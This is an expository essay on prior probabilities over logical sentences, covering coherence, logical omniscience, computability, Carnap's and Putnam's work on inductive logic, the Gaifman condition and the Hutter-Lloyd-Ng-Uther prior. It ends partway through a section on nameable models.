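# Prior probabilities over logical sentences: what they should satisfy, and whether a bounded reasoner can approximate them

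## The question and the concepts it needs

A logical prior assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including mathematical sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. One example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. It has been open since the nineteenth century. What probability should someone give it today?

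Number theorists do have an argument, though not a proof, that there are infinitely many twin primes. Numbers near n are prime with a frequency of about 1/ln n. If neighbouring numbers were prime independently, n and n + 2 would both be prime with a frequency of about 1/(ln n)², and summing this over all n gives infinitely many twin pairs. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs n, n + 1 that are both prime, which is false because one of the two is always even. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood corrected the estimate to account for divisibility by small primes, and the corrected version still predicts infinitely many twin pairs.

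Partial results are harder to weigh. Zhang Yitang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. A collaborative project cut the figure to 246 a year later, and 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, reported a further cut to 186. Su Weijie, the statistician who announced it, said that the remaining obstacle to reaching 2 is structural and that better numerical optimisation will not remove it. His assessment is relevant to how soon a proof may come, but much less relevant to whether the twin prime conjecture is true.

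Mathematicians put numerical probabilities on mathematical claims. After a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced in November 2026, James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

Computations raise the same question more plainly. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random and a known procedure would find it, given far more computing power than anyone has. Yuan's other example is a large number N that nobody has tested for primality, where a reasonable first guess at the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N. For N near 10^100, that is about 1 in 230.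 Someone who then notices that N is odd should double that probability, even though they have learned only a fact of arithmetic. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, give the more practical example of predicting which of two programs will finish sooner on a particular dataset when running both would take too long.

Ordinary probability theory handles another kind of ignorance well. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) recounts the mathematician Émile Borel's point that it makes sense to be uncertain about a coin that has already landed but that nobody has looked at. Looking at the coin would supply the missing fact. Finding the digit of π requires no new facts, only a calculation that nobody has done.

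### Sentences, theories and models

The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and equality, and for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→), "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). A sentence is a formula with no free variables. "There is an x such that x is even" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because it has no truth value until x is given a value.

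A theory is a set of sentences that serve as axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms state that zero is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and how to compute sums and products one step at a time. They also include induction, the principle that if a property expressible in the language holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check whether a list is a proof, so by working through all finite lists it can eventually print every theorem of PA. But it cannot in general determine that a given sentence will never be printed.

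A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA consists of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has other models, which contain additional elements larger than every ordinary number. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem states that a theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. His incompleteness theorems imply that PA, if it is consistent, neither proves nor refutes some sentences, including "PA is consistent" coded as a claim about numbers. Each such sentence is therefore true in some models of PA and false in others. A complete theory proves or refutes every sentence of its language, so a complete consistent extension of PA settles every sentence that PA leaves open.

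### Coherence

Let T be a theory and let P give each sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent with respect to T if it satisfies two axioms, here in the form that Garrabrant and colleagues use:

1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves ¬(φ ∧ ψ), then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar rules follow. A sentence and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1. If T proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other and their disjunction is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) = 1 and therefore P(φ) = P(ψ). If T proves φ → ψ, then ψ is equivalent to φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ¬φ), whose two parts exclude each other, so P(ψ) ≥ P(φ). Hosni and Landes list this rule as a separate axiom for a simple language without quantifiers, and remark that their list is slightly redundant.

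The usual defence of these rules is that a coherent reasoner never accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose. Yuan traces this argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to both φ and ¬φ should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if φ is true, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if φ is false. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not φ is true.

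Coherence still leaves many probabilities undetermined. Suppose P gives 0.9 to the twin prime conjecture and 0.9 to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The probability that both are true can then be anything from 0.8 to 0.9, by the bounds that Hosni and Landes credit to Maurice Fréchet. The two axioms don't determine which value in that range P should assign, or whether it should give either conjecture 0.9.

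A representation theorem, which Yuan and Garrabrant et al. both attribute to Haim Gaifman, describes exactly which probability assignments the axioms allow. P is coherent with respect to T if and only if there is a probability measure over the complete consistent extensions of T such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the probability that an extension drawn at random from that measure contains φ.

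Any such measure yields a coherent P, because every complete consistent extension contains all the theorems of T and none contains two sentences that T proves incompatible. For the converse, we can list all sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and build a tree that forks at each one into "true" and "false". The first n choices along a path correspond to a conjunction such as φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, to which P assigns a probability. By the second axiom, the probability at each fork equals the sum of the probabilities of its two branches, so these probabilities define a single measure over infinite paths. A path that contradicts T must do so after finitely many choices, since a proof uses only finitely many sentences, and from that point on its conjunction has probability 0. The measure therefore assigns probability 1 to the set of paths consistent with T.

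With only two independent sentences p and q there are four complete theories. Suppose they have these weights:

| | q true | q false |
|---|---|---|
| **p true** | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **p false** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Then P(p) = 0.7 and P(q) = 0.6. Conditioning is the standard rule for learning that a sentence is true. The probability of φ given ψ is P(φ ∧ ψ)/P(ψ), which amounts to deleting every theory in which ψ is false and scaling up the rest. In the table, learning q changes the probability of p from 0.7 to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The rule applies only when P(ψ) is above 0, and a sentence with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever else the reasoner learns.

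### Logical omniscience

Suppose a program halts after a million steps and outputs 7. The record of those steps is finite, so arithmetic can code it as a single number, and PA can prove that each step follows from the one before. PA therefore proves that the program outputs 7, and the same goes for every program that halts, however long it runs. By the first axiom, a coherent P gives probability 1 to the correct output. For example, it gives probability 1 to the correct value of the 10^100th digit of π and 0 to the other nine.

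A reasoner is logically omniscient if it already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The standard theory of rational belief assumes that reasoners are logically omniscient, but no finite reasoner is, and this is called the problem of logical omniscience. Someone halfway through a long calculation who assigns probability 1/10 to each possible value of a digit they haven't yet computed violates the rules of coherence, though it is hard to see what else they should do.

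Conditioning cannot represent learning a theorem, because if T proves ψ then P(ψ) is 1 from the start, and conditioning on a sentence of probability 1 changes nothing. Yuan contrasts this with a reasoner who accepts PA and later comes to believe that PA is consistent. That reasoner can condition on the new belief, which removes the models in which PA is inconsistent. A reasoner who computes another thousand digits of π has also learned something, but the coherent framework has no operation for this.

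Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent assignment as the state a reasoner could reach by thinking forever, and say that over PA it must give probability 1 to all true statements about the behaviour of computations. This is slightly too strong, because it holds for the outputs of programs that halt but not for every program that runs forever. For example, a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction in PA never halts if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove this, so a coherent assignment may give "it never halts" a probability below 1. Even a reasoner who has thought forever can therefore remain uncertain about some sentences, and it helps to sort these by their form.

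### Π1 and Π2 sentences

A Π1 sentence states that every number passes some mechanical check. Goldbach's conjecture is an example, because a program can check whether a given even number is the sum of two primes by trying every pair of smaller primes. If a Π1 sentence is false, some number fails the check, and PA can prove that it fails. So if Goldbach's conjecture is false, PA refutes it, and if PA leaves it undecided, it is true of the ordinary numbers. Every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never halts.

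A Π2 sentence has the form "for every number there is another that passes a mechanical check with it." One example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every n there is a p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime. No finite search can settle it, because twin primes could stop after the first ten billion pairs or resume after a long stretch without any. Evidence for a Π1 sentence accumulates as more numbers pass its check, since any of them could have failed. It is less clear what a reasoner should count as evidence for a Π2 sentence.

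### Three grades of access

An assignment of probabilities to infinitely many sentences is an infinite object, and it matters how far a program can compute or approximate it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program halts. A program can still guess. At stage n, it runs the target program for n steps and answers "halts" if the target has stopped by then, and "does not halt" otherwise. Its answers change at most once and always end up correct. But even after a million answers of "does not halt", an observer cannot tell whether the answer will change.

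A probability is computable if a program can output it to any requested accuracy and guarantee that accuracy. It is limit-computable (Garrabrant and colleagues say "approximable") if a program can output guesses that converge to it, even if nothing indicates how close each guess is. Whether a program halts, for example, is limit-computable but not computable.

The weakest of the three grades is arithmetical definability. An assignment P is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic is true, in the standard model, of exactly those pairs of a sentence φ and a fraction q for which q is less than P(φ). Such a formula can nest "for all" and "there is" deeply enough that no guessing procedure always settles on the right answer. For example, whether a program halts on every input is a Π2 question, and a short formula defines the right answer, but every guesser gets it wrong for some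 program. Given any guesser, we can build a program that, on input n, waits until the guesser answers "no" about that same program at some stage after n, and then halts. If the guesser settles on "yes", the program waits forever on all large inputs, and if it settles on "no", the program halts on every input, so the guesser is wrong in both cases.

No coherent assignment over PA is computable, and a similar trick shows why. If a program could compute a coherent P, we could write a program g that computes the probability of "g outputs 1" to within 1/4, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since g always halts, PA proves what it outputs. If g outputs 0, the probability of "g outputs 1" is 0, so the estimate was at most 1/4 and g would have output 1. If g outputs 1, that probability is 1, so the estimate was at least 3/4 and g would have output 0.

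Limit-computable coherent assignments exist, and one of them is easy to build. The construction goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. A program can approach this assignment by treating each sentence as acceptable until it finds a refutation. The result is a single complete theory that satisfies both axioms, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. The probability of a sentence that PA cannot decide may depend only on where the sentence was in the list.

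One assignment gives probability 1 to every sentence of arithmetic that is true in the standard model and 0 to every other sentence. It is coherent and as accurate as possible about arithmetic, but it falls outside all three grades because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

### Two questions

One line of research concerns what the ideal assignment looks like. Coherence doesn't rule out poor assignments, such as the arbitrary theory built from a list, so further conditions are needed. Two candidates are the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of "all x are F" to the probabilities of its instances, and non-dogmatism, which rules out probability 0 for a broad class of sentences that could be true. Each added condition may make the ideal harder for a program to approach, and an ideal that no program can approach is of limited use as a guide.

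The other line of work concerns what a bounded reasoner, with finite time and memory, should believe on the way to that ideal, while most consequences are still underived. An answer about the ideal does not settle this question. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a program can converge to a coherent assignment while giving arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a computation until it finishes running that computation. It could assign probability 0.99 to "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" for longer than the age of the universe, correct itself once it had computed the digit, and still count as coherent in the limit. They want constraints that apply earlier. For example, if a program f can return 0, return 1 or run forever on each input, a reasoner should come to give "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" probabilities that sum to at most 1 before it can run f on n.

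## Requirements from inductive logic, 1950 to 1982

Philosophers of science did much of the early searching for conditions beyond coherence. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap tried to define by logic alone how strongly evidence e supports a hypothesis h, which he called the degree of confirmation. He proposed fixing a prior P over the sentences of a formal language and measuring this support by the conditional probability of h given e. His languages had names for individuals and a few predicates such as "is black". He narrowed the choice of P mainly by symmetry, requiring, for example, that swapping two names leave every probability unchanged.

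### Carnap and universal laws

One prior that meets Carnap's requirements follows a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace. If k of the first n ravens were black, the next raven is black with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). For example, if all of the first 98 ravens were black, the next is black with probability 99/100.

To find the prior probability that the first n ravens are all black, we multiply the successive predictions:

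1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

"All ravens are black" implies that the first n are black, so a coherent P gives it a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). If there are infinitely many ravens, this bound holds for every n, so the probability of the law is 0.

Conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0, so observing black ravens never makes the law more probable. After seeing a million ravens, all black, someone who follows Laplace's rule is almost certain that the next one is black. They give a probability of about one half to the next million all being black, but still give the law a probability of 0.

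Other priors of this type have the same defect. In 1952 Carnap described a family of them with a parameter λ. If k of the first n ravens are black, the next is black with probability (k + λ/2)/(n + λ). Laplace's rule is the case λ = 2, and a larger λ makes the learner respond more slowly to evidence. After n ravens that are all black, the next is not black with probability (λ/2)/(n + λ). These probabilities shrink roughly like 1/n, so their sum is infinite, and an endless run of black ravens has probability 0 for every λ above 0. Setting λ to 0 avoids this only by making the learner certain, after a single black raven, that all the others are black.

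Carnap did not think that predictions needed laws, according to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018). On his view, it is enough that the next raven is very probably black. This view is less convincing in mathematics, where people care about Goldbach's conjecture because it covers every even number, not because of what it implies about the next one.

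In the 1960s Jaakko Hintikka avoided giving universal laws probability zero by assigning the prior in two stages. He first spread probability over general descriptions of the world, each stating exactly which kinds of individuals exist, and then applied a rule like Carnap's within each description. In a simplified version for ravens, "all ravens are black" gets probability 0.1 and Laplace's rule governs the remaining 0.9. The first n ravens are then all black with probability 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1). After 9 black ravens the law has probability 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and after 99 it has about 0.92. With a few one-place predicates there are only finitely many general descriptions, so it is easy to give each a positive probability. A language that includes arithmetic can express infinitely many laws, and it is much harder to say how much probability each should get, or whether a machine could work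 with the resulting prior.

### Putnam's two demands and the diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam raised both of these problems. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) draw two demands from his papers. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible, since Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine". Mercier et al. take the language of arithmetic as the minimum that is rich enough, and computability as the standard for accessibility. They add that real science needs a still richer language, because physics and statistics use real and complex analysis.

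In 1963 Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable regularity. His argument uses one predicate G and an endless list of individuals in a fixed order. A computable hypothesis is a program that outputs, for each individual in turn, whether it is G. Putnam required that if some computable hypothesis is true, then from some point on P should give a probability above 1/2 to what that hypothesis predicts for the next individual. He argued that scientists would detect any such pattern sooner or later, so an adequate reconstruction of their reasoning must do so too.

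He also required that P be something a machine could use. His original condition was that a program can work out how many further confirming cases would lift the next prediction above 1/2. Later versions of the argument, including Sterkenburg's, simply require P to be computable. Given a computable P, we can construct a sequence on which it fails:

1. Compute the probability that the first individual is G. If it is above 1/2, let the first individual be not G, and otherwise let it be G.
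2. Compute the probability that the second individual is G, given the outcome just chosen for the first, and choose its outcome by the same rule.
3. Continue in this way for every later individual, always conditioning on all the outcomes chosen so far.

Since P is computable, so is the resulting sequence. But every outcome in it has a probability of at most 1/2 given the outcomes before it, so a learner who uses P never comes to expect the sequence. Applied to Laplace's rule, the construction begins as follows:

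| Raven | Black ravens so far | Probability of black | Outcome chosen | Probability of that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | black | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | not black | 1/3 |
| 3rd | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | black | 1/2 |
| 4th | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | not black | 2/5 |
| 5th | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | black | 1/2 |
| 6th | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | not black | 3/7 |

The ravens alternate between black and not black. This pattern is obvious, but Laplace's rule misses it because the rule depends only on how many ravens were black, not on their order. A more sophisticated P could predict the alternation, but the construction would then produce a more complicated sequence that this P fails to predict.

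The argument still holds if a program can compute P only to within 0.01, because the construction keeps the probability of each chosen outcome at or below 0.51, so the predictions never approach certainty. It also holds if P gives some chosen outcome probability 0, because P then rules out what actually happened, and conditioning on the observed outcomes is undefined from then on.

The same argument showed that no coherent assignment over PA is computable. Here, the requirement to learn from observations is enough to make P fail, even though P does not have to account for any theorems of arithmetic.

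Sterkenburg reports two replies from Carnap. The first was that his published systems did not assume any order among the individuals, although he accepted elsewhere that order would have to matter eventually. The second was that some patterns are not worth learning. Putnam's example was a law that exactly the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". He wanted to consider only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of immediately preceding ones. That restriction may be reasonable for physics, but it is hard to justify for a prior over arithmetic, because it excludes laws about primes.

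Putnam thought that the fault lay in Carnap's approach and that the hypothetico-deductive method escaped it. This method considers hypotheses as people propose them, and at each moment accepts the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually accepts it and never gives it up. Sterkenburg denies that this is an advantage, because Putnam is comparing a general scheme with a specific method. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole procedure is computable and we can construct a sequence that it misses. If the source of hypotheses is left open, a Bayesian can use it too, by giving each new hypothesis some weight when it arrives.

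### How close a learner can come

If we drop the demand for computability, we can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the standard construction. There are countably many programs, so we can give every computable probability measure over infinite sequences a positive weight, with the weights adding to at most 1, and take the weighted average ξ. Suppose the true sequence is computable and the measure that predicts it with certainty has weight 1/1000. Then ξ gives every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least 1/1000. That probability is the product of the probabilities ξ gave each outcome, given the earlier ones. At most nine of these can be 1/2 or less, because ten would make the product at most 1/1024.

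The bound also holds for sequences that follow no computable pattern. Let the penalty for each prediction be minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Then on every sequence, the total penalty of ξ exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's weight. So ξ does almost as well as the best computable predictor. By Putnam's argument, however, ξ is not itself computable. The list of measures it uses cannot be computed, because some programs that look like predictors run forever on certain inputs, and no program can list every computable measure while leaving these programs out.

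Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and Leonid Levin in 1970 got around the trouble with the list by admitting programs that may get stuck. A program can list this larger class, and the class has a member that does at least as well as any other, up to a constant. Its probabilities are not computable, but a program can approach them from below. In a 2018 paper, Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right and that no universal learning machine is possible. The Solomonoff-Levin approach would give one, he argues, if the members of the larger class were all the possible learning machines. But a learning machine has to make predictions, and a prediction is a conditional probability, the ratio of two unconditional ones. Even when a program can approach both from below, their ratio may move up or down as the approximations improve. The predictions are therefore harder to approximate than the probabilities they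 come from, and Putnam's argument applies to them again.

*Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (Zaffora Blando, 2025) studies when two computable learners come to agree. Let μ and ν be two priors over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if ν gives positive probability to every event to which μ does, then, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference, over all events, between their conditional probabilities shrinks to 0 as data come in.

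Without this condition the disagreement can last forever. Suppose μ describes tosses of a fair coin and ν describes a coin that gives 0 a third of the time. Both give positive probability to every finite string of results. But μ gives probability 1 to "the frequency of 0s tends to 1/2" and ν gives it probability 0, and no amount of data changes either value. If a prior gives weight 1/4 to the fair coin and 3/4 to the biased one, its probabilities will converge to those of whichever of the two is right.

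Zaffora Blando gives conditions for agreement in terms of which sequences count as random. A random sequence should obey statistical laws that hold with probability 1, such as the law of large numbers. For the fair coin, no sequence obeys all such laws, because each one belongs to a set of probability 0 that contains only itself. Per Martin-Löf therefore considered only exceptions that a program can describe. His tests are series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, …, where a program can list the finite strings that make up each set and Uₙ has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails a test if it lies in all the sets, and it is random relative to μ if it fails no test. Zaffora Blando shows that if μ and ν are computable and every sequence that is random relative to μ is also random relative to ν, then ν comes to agree with μ. The same holds for several other definitions of randomness.

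A related question is when a single learner converges to the truth. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, a Bayesian assigns prior probability 1 to convergence, meaning that as data accumulate, the conditional probability of an event tends to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false. Philosophers have objected that this proves little, since the Bayesian might simply have assigned probability 0 to the set of sequences on which convergence fails. According to *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024), the set of sequences on which a learner with a computable prior succeeds is not arbitrary in this way, because it coincides with a standard class of random sequences. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses these results to answer the sceptics. However, *Schnorr Randomness and Effective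 Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) proves that a computable Bayesian who is estimating a parameter can fail to converge to its true value even when that value is computable.

These theorems are compatible with Putnam's argument because his sequence is never random relative to the prior it defeats. That prior gives the first n outcomes a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a program can compute them, so the sets of sequences that share those n outcomes form a Martin-Löf test that his sequence fails. It may be fair for someone observing ravens to treat computable sequences as exceptions, but they are ordinary in mathematics, where the digits of π and the positions of the primes are both computable.

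### The Gaifman condition

A prior also has to connect "all x are F" with the individual cases. In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), Haim Gaifman studied a condition that does this. If the names are 0, 1, 2 and so on, it states that for every formula ψ(x),

P(∀x ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) ∧ ψ(1) ∧ … ∧ ψ(n)) as n → ∞

or equivalently that the probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)". Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after Gaifman in 1966, in a paper that extended his results to languages with infinitely long conjunctions.

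Coherence already guarantees half of the Gaifman condition. "All x are F" implies each of the finite conjunctions, so its probability can't be higher than the limit of theirs. It can be lower, because a model may contain objects without names. For example, "PA is consistent" states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA. If this is true, PA proves it for each number, so every finite conjunction has probability 1. The Gaifman condition then requires the whole sentence to have probability 1, but a coherent P may give it 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 on models in which an unnamed element codes such a proof.

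The condition is compelling if every object has a name, because "All swans are white" then means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on for every swan. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows from coherence in this case, provided that coherence means agreement with all the models whose objects are exactly the named ones. A coherent P then corresponds to a probability measure over these models. In each model, "there is an F" is true exactly when some named object is F. The set of models in which one of the first n named objects is F grows with n, and the union of these sets is the set of all models with an F. The probability of a union of growing sets is the limit of their probabilities, so the condition holds.

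Mercier and colleagues also mention reasons to accept it when some objects may have no name. An empiricist might hold that no uncertainty should remain after all the observations in an endless sequence. Someone more practical might say that an inductive logic only has to deal with the countably many things we could come across.

The Gaifman condition also affects learning. Suppose the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards a limit of 0.1 as n grows. Under the condition, the law that all ravens are black has a prior probability of 0.1, and its probability given n black ravens tends to 0.1/0.1 = 1. If P instead gives the law 0.05 and leaves the other 0.05 for the possibility that some unnamed raven is a different colour, the probability of the law never rises above one half, however many black ravens are observed. The condition doesn't help with Laplace's rule, because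 the limit there is already 0.

Repeated use of the condition fixes the probability of every sentence once P has values for the sentences without quantifiers. For a sentence with the form of the twin prime conjecture, "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", it gives

P(∀x ∃y R(x, y)) = limₙ limₘ P(for each x ≤ n there is a y ≤ m such that R(x, y))

where m goes to infinity first, and then n. Each further switch between "for all" and "there is" adds another limit. If P is computable on the sentences without quantifiers, a single limit leaves it limit-computable, but limits inside limits generally do not. So the condition that makes P well behaved on general claims also tends to make P less accessible.

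### Gaifman and Snir's framework

Gaifman and Marc Snir took up both of Putnam's demands in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982). They started from the language of arithmetic and added empirical predicates, such as B(n) for "the nth raven is black". Their models all contain the ordinary natural numbers with the usual addition and multiplication, and differ only in the empirical predicates. A sentence that is true in all these models gets probability 1, and probabilities add for sentences that are never true together. Every number has a name, so the Gaifman condition holds.

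The resulting language can express Putnam's law that exactly the prime-numbered positions are red. It can also express statistical hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that the proportion of black ravens tends to 1/2. This means that for every k there is an m such that, from the mth raven on, the proportion stays within 1/k of 1/2.

Gaifman and Snir also introduced the term "non-dogmatic" for a prior that gives positive probability to every possible hypothesis, which in their framework means every hypothesis that is true in at least one model. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) relates the idea to Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event with probability 0, singled out in advance, will not happen. Anyone who accepts this principle should give positive probability to whatever could happen. Laplace's rule violates the requirement because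 it gives probability 0 to "all ravens are black". A prior can give positive probability to every possible sentence because there are only countably many sentences, but it cannot do the same for every infinite sequence of ravens, because there are uncountably many.

The strong version of non-dogmatism requires a positive probability for every consistent sentence, and Hutter and colleagues point out that the Gaifman condition rules this out. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not refute the sentence "PA is inconsistent", but a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition must give that sentence probability 0. The weaker version requires a positive probability only for sentences that have a nameable model. It is compatible with the Gaifman condition, and Hutter and colleagues constructed a prior that satisfies both.

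Accessibility is a greater problem. Every truth of arithmetic holds in all of Gaifman and Snir's models and therefore gets probability 1. By Tarski's theorem, no such P is arithmetically definable. Gaifman and Snir therefore called P definable if a formula of arithmetic defines its values on the elementary empirical sentences, which combine statements such as B(3) and B(17) using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". These values determine all the others.

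By this standard, a prior that treats each raven's colour as a fair coin toss is as simple as can be. It gives each possible list of colours for the first n ravens a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which a program can compute immediately. But it also gives a probability to "the first raven is black and Goldbach's conjecture is true". That probability is 1/2 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, and nobody knows whether the conjecture is true.

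Even the relaxed standard conflicts with non-dogmatism, by an extension of Putnam's argument. Suppose P is non-dogmatic and a formula of arithmetic defines its values on the elementary empirical sentences. We can again define a sequence of colours in which every outcome has a probability of at most 1/2 given the earlier ones. A formula of arithmetic can define this sequence, using the formula for P, although there may be no program that computes it. The language therefore contains a sentence stating that the ravens follow this sequence. The sentence is true in some model, so P must give it a positive probability. But P gives the first n outcomes a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the sentence gets 0, which is a contradiction. A prior definable in Gaifman and Snir's sense must therefore be dogmatic about some law that its language can express. According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman regards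 this kind of trade-off between the richness of a language and the complexity of its priors as an important and neglected problem, and credits Putnam with noticing it first.

Mercier and colleagues object to the relaxed standard itself. The only arithmetical symbols in an elementary empirical sentence are the numerals that label the individuals, so in their view a prior definable only on these sentences does not represent beliefs about anything that needs arithmetic to express. Arithmetic was added to cover richer hypotheses, and the probabilities of those hypotheses are still not definable.

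The framework also assigns every sentence of pure arithmetic a probability of 0 or 1, so it cannot represent uncertainty about mathematics. This is a reasonable simplification for studying uncertainty about ravens, where the mathematics can be taken as given, but it makes the framework useless for estimating how probable the twin prime conjecture is.

Mercier and colleagues consider and reject a partial remedy, which is to require definability only up to a chosen number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". Tarski's theorem applies to arithmetical truth as a whole, but for any fixed number of alternations, some formula defines truth for the sentences within that limit. However, a computable prior could then cover only sentences in which every quantifier has an explicit bound, such as "every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes", and not Goldbach's conjecture itself.

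## The prior of Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther, 2011 to 2013

Gaifman and Snir built the truths of arithmetic into their framework and gave each probability 1. Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther wanted a prior for general use, in which the axioms of arithmetic have probabilities like any other sentences. They asked how someone who has probabilities for a few sentences should assign probabilities to all the others. They presented their work at a workshop in New York in 2011 and published the full version in the *Journal of Applied Logic* in 2013.

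### The wish list

Hutter and colleagues wanted the answer to satisfy six wishes. The table matches each wish with the technical condition that secures it.

| Wish | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. The probabilities agree with what the reasoner already knows | P takes the given values on the given sentences |
| 2. Inference is consistent | P is coherent |
| 3. Inference reduces to deductive logic when the probabilities are 0 and 1 | P is coherent, so whatever follows from sentences of probability 1 also has probability 1 |
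| 4. Bayesian inductive reasoning is possible | The prior is positive on the sentences that the reasoner may have to condition on |
| 5. The reasoner learns in the limit | The Gaifman condition holds, and the law to be learned has a positive prior |
| 6. Observations can confirm universal claims | The Gaifman condition holds, and the prior is non-dogmatic |

The sixth wish, that universal hypotheses can be confirmed, is the hardest to satisfy. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2013) wrote in a shorter paper, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, that most earlier systems, if not all, could not confirm such hypotheses. Laplace's rule is one example.

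Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther use higher-order logic, which has variables for properties and functions as well as for objects. They chose it because everyday mathematics translates into it almost directly. Higher-order logic can state induction in a single sentence that begins "for every property p", whereas PA needs a separate axiom for each formula. Most of their results depend only on the compactness theorem, which states that a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets has one. That theorem also holds for the first-order language of PA, so those results carry over.

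### Nameable models

Suppose a language has a name for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and a predicate B for "is black". Hutter and colleagues describe a model that contains these numbers and a second line of unnamed numbers, endless in both directions. Everything in the model is black except one of the unnamed numbers. A reasoner who is certain that this model is the right one therefore gives probability 1 to "n is black" for every named n, but probability 0 to "everything is black".

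This cannot happen in a nameable model, where a named object satisfies a formula φ(x) whenever any object does. Hutter et al. state the definition for functions: if two terms of the language denote different functions, the functions must differ at some named argument. The version for formulas follows because a property is a function from objects to "true" or "false". If some object satisfies φ, then φ differs from the property that nothing has, so the two must differ at a named object, and that object satisfies φ. A nameable model may still contain unnamed objects, as long as every expressible property of an unnamed object also belongs to some named object.

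Whether a consistent theory has a nameable model depends on the vocabulary. If we add enough names to the language, every consistent theory has a nameable model, because for each true "there is" claim we can introduce a new name for something that makes it true.

The Gaifman condition holds exactly when the nameable models together have probability 1. To see why, let t₁, t₂, t₃, … be a list of all the names, including compound ones such as "3 + 5". For a formula φ(x), consider the models in which φ is true of every named object but not of every object. These models have probability

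lim P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)) − P(∀x φ(x))

and the Gaifman condition states that this difference is 0. Every model that is not nameable belongs to such a set for some φ. There are only countably many formulas, so if each of the sets has probability 0, their union does too.

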